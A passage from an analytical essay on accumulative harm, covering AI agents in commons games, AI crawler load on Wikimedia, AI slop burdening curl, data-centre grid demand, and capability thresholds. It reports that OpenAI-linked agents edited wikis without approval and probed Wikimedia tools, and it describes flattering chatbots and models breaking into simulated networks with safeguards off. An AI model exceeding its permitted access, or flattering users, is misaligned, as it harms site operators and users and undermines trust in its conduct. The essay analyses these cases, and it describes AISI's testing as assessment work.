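From the second round onward, participants chose the unsafe option 58 per cent of the time on average. The figure was 64 per cent when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, people were no safer at 90 per cent than at 60, and those who liked gambling did not take more risks in the race.

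The payoffs explain much of this. Over nine rounds, the expected length of the game, two players who always choose safe get 59 points each. If both always choose unsafe and the maximum risk is 60 per cent, each can expect only 27. But a player who stays safe against an unsafe rival gets about 5, because the rival wins the prize, so matching the rival is better. Even against a safe rival, a player is tempted to choose unsafe, because one unsafe move in nine rounds wins the whole prize by half a step, at a risk of about 7 per cent.

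The strongest pattern in the data fits this reasoning. After controlling for race position, players' odds of choosing the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high when their opponent had just chosen it. A player who would otherwise choose it half the time would choose it about 70 per cent of the time.

The evidence about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han give no simple percentage for players who were behind, only estimates from a statistical model. When both players had just chosen safe, each further step behind raised a player's odds of choosing unsafe by about a third, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 57 per cent. This result is only just statistically significant, and it loses significance when the model leaves out what the player did in the first round. When both had just chosen unsafe, the model estimates the opposite effect,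 with the player in front slightly more likely to choose unsafe again. The researchers acknowledge that they looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. The experiment gives good reason to think that people copy a rival's risk-taking, but much less reason to think that the player who is behind starts it.

The players also did not share a limit. A winner who suffered a setback lost their own earnings, and the rival lost nothing. If one player's accident could ruin both, as some formal models of AI races assume, playing safe would probably look even less attractive, because the other's accident could still ruin a safe player.

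### Companies and states

Participants in these experiments could not lose anything they had owned beforehand. Milinski's students risked money that the researchers had just given them, and the prize in the AI race was worth less than a cup of coffee. Companies answer to shareholders and courts, and governments can negotiate for years, link climate to trade and punish each other for cheating. The games mostly left this out. They also lasted only minutes, and players who know which round is the last have a reason to cooperate less in that round, which a fishing village or a country does not have.

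It is hard to say whether these differences make cooperation easier or harder for governments than for laboratory groups. Governments can make enforceable agreements, which should help them cooperate. But in Milinski's experiments the people who decided were also the people who stood to lose, and no one represented later generations, such as the great-grandchildren in Shue's argument.

Higher stakes alone would not overturn Barrett and Dannenberg's result about thresholds. If carting a unit cost €1 million and a dead pond cost each household €20 million, the dividing line would still be a range of 20 units. The result depends on the ratio between the cost of holding back and the user's own loss, and real users may bear less of the loss than players do. Suppose one household rents its house and can move away for €5. It will not pay €10 to cart its share, even if it knows the exact threshold.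 A company whose owners can walk away from a bankruptcy is in a similar position. The researchers chose the ratio, so the experiments cannot show how large it is for any real company or state.

Participants in the AI race experiment had an average age of 28, and 44 per cent were South African. Even with a representative sample, it would be unclear whether a board of directors chooses as its members would alone. The differences between versions of a game are more likely to apply to companies than the percentages are. A company may well copy a rival's shortcuts, but there is no reason to expect it to take them 58 per cent of the time.

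### AI agents as the players

Researchers have also run such games with AI agents, programs built on language models that choose their own actions. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), five commercial models played Milinski's game, usually as six copies of the same model, with the chance of loss set at eleven levels from zero to certainty. Four models paid roughly a fair share at every level above zero, and four paid even at zero, when paying could only cost them money.

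The agents look more cooperative than Milinski's students, but this is partly habit. At a 10 per cent risk, agents who pay a fair share keep 20 units each, when they could expect 36 by paying nothing. Several models correctly identified which choice was worth more at a given risk but kept paying the same amount. Plainer instructions made no difference. When the instructions said that only the agent's own earnings mattered, most models paid less at zero risk, but only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna moved from paying little at low risk to paying a fair share at high risk. The habit is also fragile in groups whose members behave differently. If five agents pay exactly their share and the sixth stops in the last round, the pool falls just short and the whole group fails.

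Fisheries are a harder test, because agents have to work out how much they can take. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a pollution problem, only a small fraction of models sustained the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to agents' inability to reason about the long-term effects of what they took. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) reports that larger commercial models did better. Models from 2024 are now well out of date.

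Survival rates in these simulations depend heavily on how the resource refills. In *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), all 135 groups of agents still had a shared stock at the end, whichever model they ran on. This outcome was certain because each period the simulation replaced a tenth of whatever was missing from a full stock of 300. A group that took everything got 30 units back and could take everything again. In one version of the game, 13 of 60 agents running on Anthropic's Claude still went bankrupt, because on average the agents asked for slightly less than they needed to survive.

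In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents fish a shared lake for up to twelve rounds. Each needs seven fish a round and starves if it falls short after its savings run out. The fish left after each round double, up to the lake's capacity, so an empty lake stays empty. Rehm ran eight models from four companies, five times each, in three versions of the lake. In some runs the agents could write laws, such as catch limits, and pass them by majority vote. The table gives the share of runs that lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving.

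| Lake | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful: 50 fish a round for a need of 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Barely enough: supply falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little: supply falls to 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Nearly half the groups without laws failed even in a lake that had more than enough fish to feed them all. Laws seemed to help there, though the gain is no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrects for multiple comparisons. Five of the eight models did better with laws, and only Mistral Small 4 did worse.

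In the poorest lake, the agents could avoid starvation by saving enough fish early or by reducing their numbers. They often proposed laws to expel members, but laws that named the person to be expelled passed 1.6 per cent of the time. Rehm then took one such law and changed only when it took effect. It received 8 per cent of votes when the ballot showed at once who would be expelled, and 55 per cent when the expulsion lay in the future and the ballot named nobody. The fishermen of Alanya avoided a milder version of this problem by drawing lots, so that they agreed on the rules before anyone knew who would start the season at a bad site.

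A reserve of 100 fish raised survival in the poorest lake from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, mostly without expulsions, because the agents voted to share out the reserve. Letting the models reason longer before acting raised survival by the same amount, but every group that survived this way had expelled members.

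## AI load on websites, software volunteers, power grids and social institutions

Rehm's agents fished an imaginary lake, but AI systems already use real resources that other people need. Crawlers, programs that automatically visit and copy web pages, use the same servers as human readers. Volunteers spend time checking software flaw reports written with AI, and data centres draw power from the same grids as homes.

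All three capacities have flow limits. A server that can answer 1,000 requests a second can answer another 1,000 in the next second, however busy it has just been. Suppose readers send it 400 requests a second and bots start sending 300 more. The bots have used up half of the server's slack, but every page loads as fast as before, so this is depletion without harm. If the owner buys a second server to restore the slack, the bots have cost the owner money even though traffic never crossed the threshold at which service fails. If the owner does nothing and readers send 800 requests a second on a busy evening, the total of 1,100 crosses that threshold and some readers get an error message.

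### Websites

The most detailed public measurements come from the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia and Wikimedia Commons, a library of about 144 million free images, videos and other files. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reported that the bandwidth used for downloading multimedia had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, and attributed most of the growth to programs collecting images for AI models.

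Bots also use more of Wikimedia's computing resources per page than people do. Wikimedia keeps copies of recently read pages in data centres around the world, but requests for other pages have to go to a core data centre. People tend to read the same pages, while crawlers request everything, including pages that hardly anyone opens. Mueller and colleagues found that bots accounted for at least 65 per cent of the resource-intensive traffic to the core but only about 35 per cent of page views. By those figures, a bot's page view causes about three and a half times as much of this traffic as a person's.

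In December 2024, this traffic reached a limit. After former US president Jimmy Carter died, his English Wikipedia page had 2.8 million views in a day, which the site could handle. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. For about an hour, a few of Wikimedia's internet connections were full, and pages loaded slowly for some users. Engineers fixed the problem by rerouting the traffic.

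Mueller and colleagues think the site should have coped easily and that bots had used up the spare capacity it kept for such events. Suppose a connection can carry 170 units of traffic, and that readers normally use 60 and bots 30. The Carter video doubles the total from 90 to 180, which fills the connection. The total would have been 150 without the bots and 90 without the video, so neither alone would have caused the slowdown. This is a small example of what Feinberg calls accumulative harm. But if the connection could carry only 140 units, it would have filled up even without bots. Mueller and colleagues do not give the real capacity, so outsiders cannot tell which case applies.

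The slowdown itself did little harm. The bigger problem was that engineers had to keep blocking crawlers before readers noticed any trouble. Smaller sites have less spare capacity. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) reports that many open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and change, are struggling with aggressive crawlers. One of its examples is the code-hosting site SourceHut, which suffered all three kinds of damage by the account of its founder, Drew DeVault. He wrote in March 2025 that fending off crawlers was taking between 20 and 100 per cent of his working time in any given week, and that the site was having dozens of short outages a week.

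A Wikipedia editor who commented on the Wikimedia post argued that the Foundation was partly to blame. Wikipedia's text can be downloaded in bulk, which strains the servers much less than millions of separate requests. But the Foundation had offered no public bulk download of the images on Commons for over a decade, so even companies that wanted to limit the strain did not have that option. Mueller replied that crawlers also scrape material that the Foundation does offer in bulk, and that companies prefer tools that work on every website. Both points seem right. The owner of a resource can change how much damage each use does, but a better download would not have stopped crawlers that ignore the existing ones.

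### Who is using the servers?

In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation asked each bot to download media over at most two connections at once, at no more than 25 megabits a second. This limits each bot but not their total use, so a thousand compliant bots could still take 25 gigabits a second. It also burdens people with good reasons to copy everything. Wikimedia's principles protect the right to copy its projects and run them elsewhere, so that volunteers can leave if the Foundation goes wrong. If the files on Wikimedia Commons average 4 megabytes each, copying them all at the permitted speed would take almost six years.

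Fairer limits depend on knowing who is using the resource. A fisherman at Alanya could see who was at his site, but a web server often can't tell a person from a program. Wikimedia Foundation's *اتجاهات جديدة في استخدام ويكيبيديا* (2026), a post on how people's use of Wikipedia is changing, reports that from about May 2025 the Foundation saw unusually high traffic that looked human, most of it from Brazil. The Foundation improved its detection methods, reclassified the data for March to August, and found that much of the extra traffic in May and June had come from bots designed to avoid detection. The corrected figures showed human page views about 8 per cent lower than in the same months of 2024.

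In *New global API rate limits*, Tweed (2026), a product manager at the Wikimedia Foundation, announced limits on the Foundation's application programming interfaces (APIs), which let programs fetch data without loading web pages. The Foundation could not identify the users behind about 33 per cent of API requests. Anonymous programs now get low limits, identified ones get higher limits, and approved volunteer bots are exempt. Later that month, *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026) reported that the Foundation was blocking or slowing about a quarter of automated requests, up to billions a day.

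Companies that want more can pay for a separate service. *Mining the commons* notes that the Foundation's recent deals with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others look like overdue cost recovery but also come uncomfortably close to enclosure, the fencing-off of shared land for private gain. Charging heavy users for the load they cause works like Pigou's tax, and it doesn't exclude anyone as long as ordinary access stays free. But an organisation that earns money from fast access has a reason to keep free access slow.

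According to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026), the Wikimedia Foundation complained in October 2026 that agents it links to OpenAI had sent millions of API requests, crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which searches a large database of facts. The Foundation suggested that this activity may have been one factor in a partial outage of the query service in May. The headline of Europa Press' *Wikimedia denuncia actividad no autorizada de agentes de OpenAI* (2026) lists the interruption among the agents' unauthorised activities, which is a stronger claim than the Foundation's.

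The number of requests is a poor measure of their effect. According to a commenter on the 2025 post, Wikimedia's main API received 10,000 requests a second. At that rate, five million requests amount to about eight minutes of normal traffic. A query service can fail under far fewer requests, because a single query may search much of the database. To show that the agents caused the outage, the Foundation would need to compare the work their queries required during the hours in question with the service's capacity and with the work everyone else's queries required.

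The agents also edited wikis without the approval that bots need, mostly on test pages, and tried to use Wikimedia's tools to fetch data from other sites. These acts broke rules whatever load they caused, just as a household that exceeds its agreed share of a pond breaks the rules even if the pond is still clean.

The 8 per cent fall in human readers may matter more in the long run than the bandwidth crawlers use. The Foundation attributes the fall to generative AI, search engines that answer questions directly and social media, and fears that fewer visitors will mean fewer volunteers and donors. Bandwidth is available again as soon as a crawler stops, but new volunteers come from readers, and, as with a fish stock, there must be enough of them to replace those who leave.

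### Software volunteers

A small team maintains curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that the project had been receiving about two reports of security flaws a week that year. About 20 per cent of them were what he called AI slop, meaning plausible text about flaws that did not exist. About 5 per cent had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, well below the rate in earlier years.

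Stenberg estimated that each report took up three or four people for between half an hour and three hours. At two reports a week, that comes to between 3 and 24 hours of work a week. One in twenty reports was genuine, so the team found a real flaw this way about every ten weeks, after 30 to 240 hours of work. He later put the earlier rate of valid reports at over 15 per cent, at which the same work would have found about three times as many real flaws. Some of his colleagues could give the project only about three hours a week, so a single false report could use up all of somebody's time for that week.

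Obvious AI slop was only part of the problem, because about three-quarters of the reports were neither genuine nor obviously written by AI. Some may have been unrecognised AI work, and others were probably ordinary mistakes by people hoping for a reward. Curl had paid for valid reports since 2019, spending over $100,000 on 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

In 2025 the project began asking reporters whether they had used AI, and Stenberg announced that he would ban anyone who submitted slop. At the end of January 2026 it stopped paying rewards, to remove the incentive for careless reports. Honest researchers then lost their chance of being paid because of what other people had sent in.

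Curl clearly had no spare capacity left, and the burden on the project had grown. It is harder to tell whether its service failed, meaning that a serious flaw stayed in the program because nobody had time to read the report, or that a maintainer gave up and left. Outsiders cannot see which reports went unread, and people leave volunteer projects for many reasons. Volunteers have new hours to give each week, but someone who quits in exhaustion may never come back, so overloading a project for a few months can reduce its capacity for years.

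By the spring of 2026, Stenberg said he was getting less slop but many more reports, often good ones, and spending hours a day on them. Willy Tarreau, a longtime developer of the Linux operating system, recalled that its security mailing list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and perhaps ten a week over the previous year, when the increase was slop. Since the start of 2026 it had received five to ten a day. Most were now correct, and the team had to bring in more people to handle them.

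Developers can blame people who send them slop, but someone who sends a correct report has done nothing wrong. The report helps everybody who uses the software, yet it takes at least as much of a volunteer's time as a false one because somebody must also repair the flaw. The reporters are like Kahn's newcomers to a cheap neighbourhood, none of whom seems to do wrong by arriving. The companies whose AI models find the flaws, and those whose products rely on the free code, could pay for the extra work, which seems fairer than asking reporters to keep quiet.

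### Electricity

A power grid's flow limit is stricter than a website's. Supply has to match demand at every moment, and grids can store only a little power. Grid operators therefore keep more power plants than they expect to need. The reserve margin is this spare capacity as a share of the highest expected demand. A grid with 100 gigawatts of capacity and an expected peak of 80 gigawatts has a reserve margin of 20/80, or 25 per cent.

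Part of that margin covers breakdowns. Suppose the grid has ten 10-gigawatt plants, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being out of action at the peak.

| Peak demand | Reserve margin | Chance of a shortage at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 70 gigawatts | 43 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 80 gigawatts | 25 per cent | 1.2 per cent |
| 90 gigawatts | 11 per cent | 8.6 per cent |
| 100 gigawatts | 0 | 40 per cent |

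New data centres that raise peak demand from 80 to 90 gigawatts use up half of the spare capacity and make a shortage about seven times as likely. More than nine times out of ten, nobody notices any difference. A common planning standard in North America allows one shortage in ten years. Regulators chose this risk budget, as governments chose the 1.5 °C limit on warming.

The damage jumps once a shortage starts. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 60 cycles a second. If it stays too low for too long, plants disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. In February 2021 a winter storm froze power plants and gas equipment in Texas, and the frequency stayed below 59.4 cycles a second for more than four minutes. At nine minutes, plants would have begun to disconnect automatically, and the whole grid might have gone dark.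 Operators prevented this by cutting off millions of homes, some of them for days. Data centres did not cause the shortage. Cold can disable many plants at once, so a real reserve margin gives less protection than the table suggests.

Electricity costs rise well before a shortage. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions that set what it pays power plant owners to be available in a later year. For most of its area, the price rose from $28.92 per megawatt a day for the year beginning June 2024 to $269.92 for the next year. For the year beginning June 2027, it reached a cap of $333.44, and PJM's reserve margin was still only 14.8 per cent, below its target of 20 per cent. A household that uses 3 kilowatts at the peak would pay about $32 a year at the lowest of these prices and $365 at the highest, if its supplier passed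 on the full amount.

PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of the 2025–26 capacity auction to data centres, including some that were unfinished. Not all of them run AI. Much of the cost is a transfer to power plant owners rather than a loss to society, and high prices encourage investors to build more plants. The households that pay are still worse off than they would have been without the data centres, which counts as direct harm on the usual baseline. Whether it wrongs them depends on who ought to pay for new capacity, and they have a good case that the new customers should.

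Texas has been trying to manage new load before it connects to the grid. A 2025 law requires very large new customers such as data centres to accept disconnection in a grid emergency, so that homes bear less of a shortage. In August 2026 the state paused grid approvals for data centres, which limits future demand and gives the state time to compare the power plants it expects to have with expected demand. The pause is not evidence that anyone in Texas had already lost power because of a data centre.

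Wikimedia usually learns of a crawler when the requests start, whereas a grid operator hears about a data centre years in advance. But this notice is unreliable because developers often apply in several places for a project they will build once, or not at all. A state may run short of power if it approves every application, but building enough plants to supply them all may leave its residents paying for some that nobody needs.

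A forecast of total demand also doesn't show the effect of many data centres acting at once. In July 2024 a power line fault in northern Virginia caused dozens of them to switch to backup power within moments, removing about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. Operators rebalanced the grid without a blackout. Each data centre had only protected its own equipment, which was sensible when few others were doing it.

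### Capacities that nobody meters

People also draw on shared capacities that they can't measure as directly as bandwidth or the number of power plants, such as public trust in news, the ability of courts and regulators to deal with problems, and willingness to cooperate in an emergency. Some writers on AI think its widespread use could weaken these capacities without anyone noticing until it is too late.

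The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives the fullest version of this claim in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). An existential catastrophe ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Most discussion of how AI might cause one has assumed a sudden, decisive event. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, a superintelligent machine told to make paper clips destroys humanity because people might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful atoms. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with her accumulative hypothesis, in which many less severe disruptions weaken the systems society depends on over a long time, until a shock causes a collapse from which society cannot recover.

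She describes in steps how this could happen. A disturbance begins in one place, such as an error in a widely used AI model. It spreads to other systems that depend on the model, and feedback makes it larger, as when automated traders react to one another's sales. Past a critical level, a small further disturbance produces a large change. She thinks the economy, politics and the military are linked closely enough for trouble in one to weaken the others.

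Her main illustration is a scenario set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has left people unable to agree on basic facts, and criminals break into smart home devices. Governments use AI to watch their citizens, whose trust in institutions is falling. Complex financial products designed with AI make markets fragile. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets collapse, riots follow, and governments struggling with crises at home cannot organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

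The story has the same structure as the Carter video incident. The earlier damage corresponds to the bots, which raised the ordinary level of traffic, and the cyberattack to the surge of viewers. Kasirzadeh's claim holds only if a healthier society would have survived the same attack. A sceptic could reply that an attack on the power supply of three continents is close to a decisive event on its own, and that the years of declining trust contributed little to the outcome. A milder trigger would have tested her hypothesis better.

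The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a real example from banking. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so for a long time nothing went wrong and nobody had a reason to tighten the rules. Suppose that ten banks each need 5 units of cash to operate, and that a shock costs one of them 30. If each bank holds 10 units, they have 50 to spare between them and the others can rescue the one in trouble. If each holds 8, they have 30 to spare, which is just enough. The shock therefore does no more visible damage as reserves fall from 10 to 8, but if each bank holds 7.9, they have only 29 to spare and the rescue fails.

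Central banks now look for this limit with stress tests, which calculate what a given shock would do to banks in their present condition. A stress test can locate a sharp threshold without anybody crossing it, and grid planners use similar calculations to set reserve margins. Vredenburgh thinks researchers should develop such methods for measuring how vulnerable social systems are to AI. That seems the most useful proposal in this debate, but it is much harder to carry out than a bank stress test. A bank's accounts show how much cash it has, but nobody has a comparable figure for a country's trust in its courts or knows how much of that trust a given emergency would use up.

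### Objections to the accumulative hypothesis

The most serious objection to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that she does not specify the critical level. In a footnote she suggests setting thresholds using risk assessments, historical precedent, expert opinion and regular monitoring, and leaves this to later work. She compares the build-up of AI harms to that of greenhouse gases, but scientists can measure carbon dioxide in tonnes and estimate how much warming each trillion tonnes will cause. Her hypothesis has no such unit, and no estimate of what one more unit would do. In a later version of the paper, she explains that the zigzag line in her diagram allows for local recoveries on the way to collapse. A good year would therefore not count against the hypothesis, and without some measure of resilience it is hard to say what evidence would.

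Researchers could test part of Kasirzadeh's account by comparing how long similar systems take to recover from similar shocks, such as how many days a hospital network needs to restore its services after a cyberattack. If recovery times kept lengthening as organisations came to rely more on AI, that would support the account, and steady or shorter times would count against it. Researchers still couldn't tell from these records when a system would collapse, just as Newfoundland's fishermen couldn't tell from falling catches how many cod were left.

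Kasirzadeh answers the related objection that the whole process is too complex to predict by arguing that this complexity is an advantage, because it leads people to study how different parts of society interact. But an accurate picture of a complicated system may still be useless for forecasting it. Her call for computer simulations to test and refine the hypothesis is more convincing.

She also responds to the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She argues that today's world is far more connected, citing Covid-19, which spread quickly from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption now spreads quickly, but it gives little reason to expect an unrecoverable collapse, since most economies recovered within a few years and the same connections let countries share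 research and vaccines.

Institutions also adapt. Wikimedia changed its limits, curl dropped its rewards, Texas paused approvals, and central banks began stress tests after a financial crisis. If societies generally respond like this, small disruptions need not add up, because each one leads to a repair. But those responses came after someone had measured the problem or a crisis had happened. Wikimedia could act because it knew its bandwidth, and Stenberg because he could count valid reports. Where nothing can be counted, people may respond late or to the wrong problem, so the objection is weakest for the capacities that Kasirzadeh worries about most. Adapting also has drawbacks. For example, a website that demands identification from everyone is safer from bots but less open to readers who have reason to stay anonymous.

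Almost everything on her list has causes other than AI. People distrusted governments and newspapers, and markets crashed, long before chatbots existed. The Wikimedia Foundation blames both AI and social media for Wikipedia's loss of readers and does not say how much each contributed. Feinberg's definition of accumulative harm allows for this, since AI need not be sufficient by itself to cause the harm. But anyone who wants AI companies to pay for the damage, or to stop causing it, needs at least a rough estimate of their share.

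### What one more deployment adds

Vredenburgh also explains why caution may fail even among people who accept the danger. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, nobody should choose a policy with a high enough chance of causing very serious harm. If a government forbids any decision with more than a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, a hundred decisions to deploy AI, each with a 0.1 per cent chance, would all pass. If the risks are independent, their combined chance is about 9.5 per cent, which the same rule would forbid if the government judged the decisions together. The principle does not specify whether to judge them singly or together.

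She adds that the principle's cut-off is probably vague, so one more deployment never seems to cross it. The vagueness is about when people should call a risk too high, and the banking system in her other example could still fail at an exact level of reserves.

Judging by expected harm, as Kagan did for the chicken shopper, avoids the problem of scope, because a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe counts as a thousandth of a catastrophe whether an official considers it alone or with ninety-nine others. But someone has to estimate that chance, and nobody can do so with much confidence for the slow weakening of institutions.

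### The comparison with social media

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, apply the idea that harm can accumulate to ordinary conversations with AI. They imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would approve them all. But over many sessions the assistant may keep confirming the same story and learn which explanations the person accepts, until the person finds it harder to consider other views.

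Li and colleagues call the tendency to underestimate such harms "trajectory neglect". They think it happens because a catastrophe or a dangerous answer is easy to picture and record, while a gradual change in someone's judgment leaves no obvious evidence and has many possible causes. Safety tests therefore tend to evaluate single answers, and a company that finds no bad ones may wrongly conclude that its product is safe to use for years.

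Li and colleagues' main evidence that individually harmless items can be harmful together comes from social media. One study they cite found that people were more likely to express moral outrage again if their earlier outraged posts had won approval. Another followed adolescents and found that social media use went with feeling better for some, feeling worse for others, and little or no change for the rest. The second result also complicates the comparison with AI, because an average across all users could hide both the people who are hurt and the people who are helped. Li and colleagues use social media as a guide to what researchers should measure, and do not claim that AI has the same effects.

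The direct evidence about AI is mixed. A four-week experiment by Fang and colleagues assigned people to different kinds of chatbot conversation and found that the kind of conversation had no significant effect on the outcomes it measured. People who used the chatbot more did worse, but they chose how much to use it, so lonelier people may have talked to it more. In a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, repeated conversations with an AI that flattered its users affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social contact. But studies of AI companions have found that people feel less lonely for a while after using them. These studies don't establish a slow decline over years, and a few weeks is too short to rule one out.

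Responsibility for these harms is easier to assign than for most others in this section, because the person whose judgment changes has usually been talking to one company's product, and the company has a record of the conversations. It doesn't have to be divided among thousands of drivers or fishing crews. If an experiment showed that one style of reply harmed people over a year, the company could change it. Kasirzadeh's scenario has no such remedy, because many companies, governments and criminals cause the damage at once.

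Li and colleagues want companies to test long sequences of conversation and follow what happens to users, with more demanding tests for a personal adviser than for a tool people use once. They accept that this is risky, because a company may need to keep and study the private conversations that make manipulation possible in order to detect a harmful pattern. They therefore recommend collecting little, asking for consent and deleting the records early. Early deletion protects users from the company but makes a ten-year decline harder to detect.

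## Releasing AI models that reach a dangerous capability level

Releasing a new AI model is much the same act as releasing the last one, and the new model may be only slightly more capable. On Hardin's principle, whether an act is harmful depends on the state of the system at the time, so a release could be harmless at one level of capability and harmful at the next. For an AI model, that state includes what the model can do, who can use it, and how quickly other people can repair the weaknesses it exposes.

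### Lines that trigger safeguards

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published safety policies with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must add safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of an expert meeting at the AI Action Summit, compares these thresholds to the number of hot days that define a heatwave. Weather services need a definition to decide when to issue a warning, even though the last hot day usually does little more damage than the one before.

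*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a capability threshold by pairing an ability with the safeguards that would be adequate for it. Reaching a threshold is therefore not evidence of harm, and a model above it with strong safeguards may be safer than one just below it with none. The survey reserves the term "red line" for an ability that no safeguards would make acceptable.

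OpenAI's policy sets two dangerous capability levels for cyberattack, "High" and "Critical", and reaching the Critical level has changed the terms of a model's release but not prevented it. In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model, and within days began releasing it to selected customers. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. According to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, OpenAI said that the public version had stricter limits than the one government researchers tested, and that users must pass a separate check to get its cybersecurity functions.

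If a developer sets the capability threshold too low, security researchers have to prove who they are before using a tool that is not dangerous. If it sets the threshold too high, criminals get a dangerous tool before the safeguards exist. The developer can loosen unnecessary safeguards later, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. This is a reason to set the threshold low, as one would for a fishery under the safe minimum standard.

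### Novices in a laboratory

Biological weapons are one of the dangers that these policies cover. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with the relevant laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the participants, 76 had ordinary internet access, and the other 77 could also use the leading AI models, with certain safety filters off.

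Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The trial found no sign that AI helped people finish, but with so few successes, it would more likely than not have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The researchers later pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 30 in 100 novices could do a task without AI, about 43 could with it, though the true figure might be anywhere from 22 to 79.

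The people with AI did get further. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Perhaps the AI group was close to finishing more often, and a somewhat better model would have produced a clear difference. Or perhaps the last steps depend on manual skill, which is hard to learn from a chatbot. The trial's results don't show which explanation is right, and the models it tested are now more than a year old.

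Anthropic's policy has separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons and for help with novel ones. In June 2026, the company published a system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In it, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not reached the threshold for novel weapons.

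This is consistent with the trial, because a model may give little help to a student who cannot keep cells alive but a lot to a trained team with money. The level at which a model becomes dangerous therefore depends on who is using it. Hong and colleagues measured what people did without knowing which group anyone was in, whereas Anthropic was judging its own product and had a commercial reason to find it below the danger threshold.

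### Breaking into simulated networks

Researchers can let a model attack a simulated computer network and count how often it succeeds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, often before release, built one such network, called The Last Ones. It imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

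No model completed it until April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that it succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported 3 of 10. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10.

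AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had solved it in every run they completed. The table's run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

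| Network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | none |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Real attackers would face more obstacles. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several of AISI's caveats: the models' safeguards were off, the network was small, and no security team was watching it. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though it did not give them any passwords. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, warned against treating the result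 as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

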